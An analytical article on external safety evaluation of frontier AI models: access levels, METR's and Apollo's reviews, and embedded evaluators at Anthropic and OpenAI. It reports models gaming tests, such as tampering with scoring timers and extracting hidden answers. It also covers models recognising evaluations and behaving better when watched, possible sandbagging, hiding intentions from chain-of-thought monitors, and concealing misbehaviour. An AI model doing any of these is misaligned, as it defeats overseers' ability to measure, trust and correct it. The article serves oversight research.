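Retesting the released model is the most useful of these checks because it doesn't rely on the developer's word about which version it submitted earlier. Epoch AI has compared developers' own GPQA scores with scores from its own runs. For a fair comparison, testers have to record how much computing the model was allowed, what instructions it was given and how its answers were scored. Otherwise, an honest difference in any of these may look like deception. Retesting also comes too late for anyone who has already relied on the first score.

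## Safety tests of frontier AI models on the developer's terms

Anyone can repeat a benchmark test once a model is on sale, but safety testers usually want to know before release whether a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, could deceive the people who run it, escape their control or help someone make a weapon. At that stage only the developer has the model, so the developer decides what outsiders may examine and for how long.

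The practice began informally in early 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic let a small team at the Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, try GPT-4 and Claude before launch. The team tested whether the models could copy themselves and gather resources without human help. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the safety document it published with the model, the team couldn't train the model further for these tasks and never had access to the version that went on sale.

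That team became METR, now an independent nonprofit. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

By 2025, outside testing was a normal part of a major launch. Outside teams tested GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers and says no payment depends on the results. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free use of the developers' models.

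### What limited access hides

Time is the most obvious limit. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, testers can run the tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat the ones that break. If they find nothing dangerous, they can conclude only that their existing tests didn't detect any danger.

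The computing budget matters in the same way. The UK institute raised the budget for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have learned only what the model could do with that many tokens, and a determined attacker might use more.

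Evaluators also need to know which version of a model they are testing, since their results may not apply to the version the public gets. A longer testing period can make this mismatch worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal during a month of testing, so an evaluator with an early checkpoint would need to repeat at least some tests on the final one.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some questions and answers. A tester who meets a refusal can't tell whether the model could have answered without these safeguards. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes the company's own tests on creating biological threats. The versions meant for release refused every question about operational planning. "Helpful-only" versions, which OpenAI had trained to answer even harmful requests, scored above 20% in every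 category of the test. An evaluator with only the release version could conclude that its refusals held up against the methods tried, but couldn't measure what the model could do for someone who got past them.

Without the chain of thought, an evaluator can't easily tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it underperformed on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. A wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but the reasoning before it may show the model working out the right answer and then deciding to give another.

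However, the chain of thought isn't a complete record of how a model reaches its answer. White-box access lets an evaluator study the activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to each word, which can reveal things the model doesn't write down. This access also helps find backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Testing inputs and outputs has proved unreliable for this because a tester would have to find the trigger.

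Grey-box access falls between the two and might include the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. A tester who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 tries to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once, while one who sees the probabilities can read the 1-in-1,000 chance from a single query.

The developer's internal records show how it trained the model, what its own tests found and what has gone wrong when employees used the model. No test of the finished model can establish these things. An evaluator without the records can report its own results, but can't say whether the developer has evidence that contradicts them. It also can't rule out that training made the model look safer than it is, for example by penalising the model for writing down bad intentions.

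### Three levels of access

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. It mentions three standards that could count as appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

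| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Best practice |
| AL2 | AL1, plus training on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1, plus detailed descriptions of internal test methods and the model's settings | At least 20 working days | State of the art |
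| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to the model's internal workings and filters | AL2, plus detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues call AL1 black-box access, although it includes the chain of thought and versions without safeguards, which is much more than an ordinary customer gets. If a report describes its access only as "black-box", readers can't tell whether it was AL1 or ordinary customer access.

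The researchers matched the levels to the code themselves, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. On that reading, the minimum standard depends partly on what the companies have chosen to give, because "best practice" means what developers already accept as good practice. But the code's standard for time, at least, is higher than what the companies were giving. Under the code, 20 working days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations, compared with less than one week for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

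Developers have real reasons to limit access. An outsider who can see word probabilities may be able to infer a model's size and parts of its design, and one with a helpful-only version could misuse it or let it leak. Supervising evaluators also takes employees' time. A refusal of white-box access is therefore weak evidence that a developer has something to hide. Charnock and colleagues think most of these risks are manageable if the model stays on the developer's servers and evaluators use a controlled connection, and that companies could provide AL2 today. The developers' reasons explain a refusal to share a model's inner workings better than they explain a one-week deadline, which mostly serves the release schedule.

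### What METR asked OpenAI to confirm

METR had 15 days to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025. It tested earlier checkpoints and received some of OpenAI's internal results. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts. On one task, making a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer to record an implausibly short time.

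This raised the possibility that a model willing to cheat for a higher score might also sandbag, or deliberately score lower. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but warned that sandbagging wouldn't necessarily be visible there.

METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5, released that August, and could read the model's reasoning in some tests. An automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But people reading the transcripts noticed that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested, and in one run it correctly named the METR exercise it was working on.

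METR also asked OpenAI to confirm the assumptions its conclusions depended on. According to OpenAI, the company's assurances included the following:

- It had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought.
- The abilities METR measured fitted the amount of computing used in training.
- It knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.
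- It knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

METR concluded that GPT-5 probably could not survive and spread on its own or sabotage AI research, and said the background information made it much more confident than in earlier evaluations. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the checklist a methodological advance.

Partner Fund Management had also asked Theranos the right questions and received specific answers, but they came from the people whose claims it was checking. METR's checklist has the same weakness, since OpenAI supplied the answers. METR was better placed than the fund because it had run its own tests first and used the answers to interpret them, while the fund had little besides the answers. Written answers also commit a company to statements that its own staff may know to be false. But if OpenAI had been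 mistaken about its training, METR's tests might not have shown it.

METR noted that the risks it was studying apply as soon as a developer starts using a model internally. It got access later than that, so even a damning result would have come after the best time to act.

### Reviewing Anthropic's own case

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to review the argument, which is different from testing a model. METR read an unredacted copy of the report and other internal documents, then asked for more evidence where the argument seemed weak.

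METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR tried to check what Anthropic had told it. METR sent a checklist like the one for GPT-5 and asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, to compare what they believed with what the company had said. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact other employees privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview was very unlikely to reveal a mistake that only another team knew about.

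Asking for details was more useful. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for more information, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised sections of its report. The pressure mattered because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, and Anthropic's case relied partly on reading them. The first answer appears to have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who accepted it would have passed it on to the public.

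METR still had to take a lot on trust. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing went into each model, which were part of the case that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than its predecessor. It saw evidence about the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring systems but didn't test the systems itself. It also relied on Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported breaches of the company's safety policy relating to sabotage. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods wouldn't have worked against a developer that tried to game the review.

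METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad aims, or to recognise tests, without needing to reason in words. METR thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities.

In 2026, METR reviewed two more Anthropic documents, both about Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with the first that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible". But it doubted how much Anthropic's behavioural tests could detect, because the model might have recognised them. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator working before release wouldn't have had that evidence.

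In the second document, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of its staff. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Anthropic also relied on evidence the public couldn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not consider whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

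### Who decides what the public reads

An evaluator who finds something alarming may not be free to publish it. OpenAI has released excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which require testers to get written approval before publishing. The excerpts also treat the outputs of unreleased models, including unreleased versions of a model, as confidential, so a finding about an early checkpoint could stay confidential even after a later version went on sale. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts, and several testers have published detailed reports under these terms.

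METR negotiated more freedom for a broader assessment in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, and METR published the results in May. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

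According to a footnote in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a company could also leave the project without an announcement at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. Nothing suggests that any company did, but readers would have no way to tell. If companies that expect bad results can leave unnoticed, those that remain will look better on average than the industry as a whole. LMArena's ranking had a similar problem when developers could test many models and publish only the best.

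Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report had been more open about redactions. It marked each one where it occurred, and METR, which had seen both the redacted and unredacted versions, confirmed this.

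METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A careful author would cut many indefensible claims anyway, but an evaluator that depends on a company for its next invitation may judge criticism more strictly than praise. METR stands by its conclusions, and these terms are more likely to have softened the report than reversed its findings. It ran another such exercise between August and October 2026.

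### GPT-5.6 Sol and an unstable measurement

Better access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a guide to getting good performance from the model, and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. This included most of what METR had lacked for o3.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In another it hid a program in its practice submissions to find out what the final tests would be.

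The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts, according to METR (2026):

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That makes sense if the question is whether the model did the work, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts avoided this bias but also removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. GPT-5.4 had earlier shown a smaller version of the problem. Its estimate fell from about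 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed its successes and removed those that came from cheating.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models. Although METR had unusually good access, it based this central conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model misbehaved and concealed what it had done. It reasoned that a company able to catch and report these would probably also notice something worse. This is reasonable up to a point, but the incidents show only that OpenAI was looking, not how much it missed, and a model that hid its misbehaviour well would not appear among them. METR similarly said that it may become more worried if later models seem much better behaved, because they might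 have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account of the evaluation. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions as a result. It added that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently when it detected a test. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds with the car's driven wheels on rollers. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted far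 more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

More laboratory tests would not have revealed this. In 2013 engineers from West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The engineers used five set routes in California, covering highways, cities and hills, and also took the Passat on a trip of nearly 2,500 miles between Los Angeles and Seattle.

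*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, so the road conditions and the equipment couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results. Both Volkswagens had met the limit when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

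Tests of three cars were enough to show a large gap, but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator ran new tests in 2015 and found that the problem remained. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted to the software that had caused the gap only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

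### Models that suspect a test

AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated in their written reasoning that they might be in a test.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else, and it may not be good at telling a test from real use. Volkswagen's software worked because ordinary driving hardly ever looked like the official test. If a model suspected a test in 95% of tests and in 90% of real conversations, its suspicion would do little to help it behave well only when tested.

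There is some evidence that models behave differently when they reason that they are being tested. Apollo Research describes an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 during tests. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate at which o3 secretly broke its instructions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, o3 still misbehaved fairly often when its reasoning mentioned a test, so an ordinary evaluation would have found the problem but understated it by almost half.

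Evaluators who rely on what a model writes may miss its suspicion that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in British government tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%). Anthropic's own study of Claude Mythos Preview found stated awareness in 0.8% of cases and used the model's activations to detect unstated awareness in 6.5%.

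Even a reassuring result is hard to interpret if the model may have recognised the test. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 tests in which a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model answered almost everything correctly, so it apparently wasn't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it was aware its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, was being tested. OpenAI reports that none of the comparison runs showed such signs. The model may have answered honestly because it realised its honesty was being tested, rather than because it is honest.

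Apollo argues that evaluators now need deeper access to deal with models that recognise tests. At a minimum, it wants them to have the raw chain of thought, versions with fewer safeguards, permission to train the model further, and the model's activations. It also wants outside evaluators to have the same tools as a developer's own testers. One such tool weakens the patterns inside a model that are linked to being tested, which makes the model more likely to treat the test as real use. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. A Volkswagen tester could have tried something similar by turning the steering wheel while the car was on the rollers.

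Apollo tests models for the leading developers, so it has an interest in better access. But much of its evidence comes from the developers' own published work, which shows that they already use these methods. Apollo wants regulators to treat access to activations as part of the state of the art under the EU code. Charnock and colleagues placed full access to activations in the "more innovative" category because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a model whose weights were secret. White-box methods also have limits, since a detector for suspicion learns from examples that researchers chose and could miss forms they hadn't thought of.

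Volkswagen's engineers knew about the cheating because they wrote the software that recognised the test, whereas an AI developer may not know that its model behaves well only when tested. The developer doesn't write instructions for this behaviour, but it could emerge from training, and the model might then mislead its developer as well as outside evaluators. A checklist, an interview or a whistleblower can reveal what a company knows, and any of these might have revealed the cheating at Volkswagen, but an honest developer misled by its own model would give sincere, incorrect answers.

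Evaluators can hope for more cooperation from an AI developer than from Volkswagen, which stood to lose if anyone measured its cars on the road. A developer whose model is deceiving it has good reason to want to know, even if it would prefer not to announce the result, and it can provide tools that no outsider could build alone. Evaluators and developers can also examine what models do in real use, as the equivalent of a road test. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting some evaluators work inside the company, where more records of that use are available.

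### Whether companies act on the findings

A good evaluation does little for safety if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to evaluations. It collected 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. It classified 211 as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk.

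For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they identified no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be something like a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding.

This is a demanding standard, and the true rate of inaction is probably lower than 86%. A developer may fix a problem quietly, or may already have been working on it when the outside report arrived. The definition also excludes some useful responses. Anthropic corrected its 2025 sabotage report after METR's questions, but that changed the company's argument rather than the model. When OpenAI asked outsiders to review its tests of gpt-oss, it adopted some of the changes they recommended to the tests, recorded which ones, and gave reasons for rejecting others.

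The study shows that an outsider usually can't find out whether companies acted on the findings, so it can't show that they ignored most of them. The evaluators also can't rely on a regulator to make companies act. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

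## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's. According to the passage of his essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), they would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on September 12. By the end of November both companies had signed up evaluators, but on quite different terms.

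Some risks arise long before a model is finished. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published later that year, argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, and how much depends partly on whether anyone is monitoring it. Apollo stood to gain from the paper's argument because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing doesn't depend on who makes it.

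### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six team members use company equipment and desks and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment staff see. METR is allowed to publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it also decides what falls into those categories.

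METR published its first large study from inside Anthropic on November 5. The work had begun on August 12, two months before the announcement, and ran for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and drew on about 15 interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours of work, or nine times the hours a venture capital firm spends on an average deal.

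METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The twofold estimate comes largely from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

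Outsiders can't repeat most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions about risk. METR discloses in the first paragraph of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR was free to state its conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

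That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would be useful to its competitors. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both quite unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, but no other expert outside the company can examine it.

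A smaller METR review, published two weeks earlier, had worse terms on paper. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers saw only the company's internal risk report, so they had little to say that Anthropic would have wanted to hide. A developer that lets evaluators see more will usually have more to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of its openness.

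The inside access did produce a public disagreement. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

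### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

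Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said when it announced this arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. The company deserves some credit for saying so, although it still went ahead with the arrangement.

The fee probably matters less than Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, because Accenture is a very large firm with many other clients. In December 2025 the two companies set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other businesses use Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture earns money when its clients trust Claude enough to adopt it, so a damaging evaluation could hurt that business. Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator rule out holding shares in the company or depending on it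 financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet these criteria, but American securities regulations are stricter for financial audits and generally bar an accounting firm from auditing a company that is also its business partner.

### The four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each has a separate piece of work.

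Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the company's means of controlling them or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on four claims to check:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert control.
- Determined testing does not bring out such behaviour.
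- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

All four are claims of absence or of the ability to detect something, so Apollo can't settle them with a successful demonstration. It needs to know how much of the training and internal use it has seen. OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of what its monitors flagged, and researchers who can explain them.

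METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI chose the run and the two sides agreed on the access, but METR decides what to look for and how within those limits. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring systems again.

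Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the shortest job. For six weeks from early December, it will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's employees use, along with the raw chain of thought, many transcripts and some of the company's written safety arguments. They may ask for more access during the review. OpenAI will decide whether to grant each request, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

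Goodfire's job is the least like an outside check. Its researchers study how models work internally and will use their tools to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of the findings, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". That is a fair description, though such work can still make models safer. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had said no.

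The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are most fully public.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Work began in August 2026, and Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Subject | Broad, including safety commitments, incidents and training | Four agreed claims about subversion | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
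| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Selected models, records and approved employees | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require it within set categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
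| Publication | METR publishes and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | A public report, with nothing about internal-only models |

METR and Transluce accept no payment for this work, but Anthropic gives METR free use of its models, and OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing, equipment and office space. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member who works there, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

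Transluce can't tell the public what it finds in the model that only employees use. The restriction is odd for a programme meant to examine models before release, and it applies when a warning would be most useful. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee could act on a finding that the public never sees, but it is part of the organisation being examined. Theranos's directors also heard a serious warning and did nothing useful with it.

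### What an employee says to an evaluator

Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week during training, Apollo could look for the gap in the records it has and publish if it found one. If it didn't have access to the records it needed, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer had said. This makes some sense, because engineers misremember things and a signed statement from the company is better evidence than a casual remark. A signed statement also makes it harder for the company to say later that its employee was mistaken.

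If OpenAI refuses, the public may learn only that it wouldn't confirm something relevant to, say, detecting bad behaviour. How worrying that is depends on how often OpenAI refuses harmless requests, just as a refusal means less in an industry where every company is secretive. One refusal in 20 requests would stand out, while 15 would suggest a cautious legal department. Apollo could help its readers by publishing how many requests it made and how many OpenAI refused.

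OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to freely. If approached by anyone else, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

This restriction could do more harm than the rule about attestation. At Theranos, junior laboratory staff knew the most about the Edison's failures, and Elizabeth Holmes would hardly have put them on a list of people for visitors to meet. OpenAI would hear about an employee's conversation with an evaluator before it had properly begun, so many employees with complaints about the company's safety work would probably keep quiet. METR had been able to contact employees privately during its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage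 report.

### Altman's promise and OpenAI's programme

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote in its announcement that the access it got in November was "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

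Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily and, he thought, had picked good evaluators. But he concluded that it did not meet Altman's September commitment, and noted that OpenAI's announcement did not mention that commitment. OpenAI instead presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Mowshowitz found that claim plausible, and hoped the pilots would lead to something closer to what Altman had promised.

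OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides seem to be right. METR's access to the company's largest training run goes well beyond what it had when it tested o3 in 2025, and six weeks is longer than the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues proposed for their two lower access levels. But an evaluator who sees only records chosen in advance can't come across problems that nobody anticipated. Employees find such problems by reading messages and overhearing arguments, which is presumably why Altman's promise sounded so impressive.

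### Whether METR is independent of Anthropic

Gyges published a fierce attack on the Anthropic plan on September 16, a month before the company announced METR's terms. Gyges argued that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove.

METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also reckons METR's free use of the companies' models is worth millions of dollars.

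The article also traces money through several organisations. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the research centre that METR grew out of. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

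METR addresses the risk of capture partly through its funding rules. It says it relies on donations, accepts none made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies, and discloses conflicts of interest that it can't remove. It has also published criticism of Anthropic that a captured evaluator would be unlikely to write. Besides the November review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said of the company's February 2026 case on automated research that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

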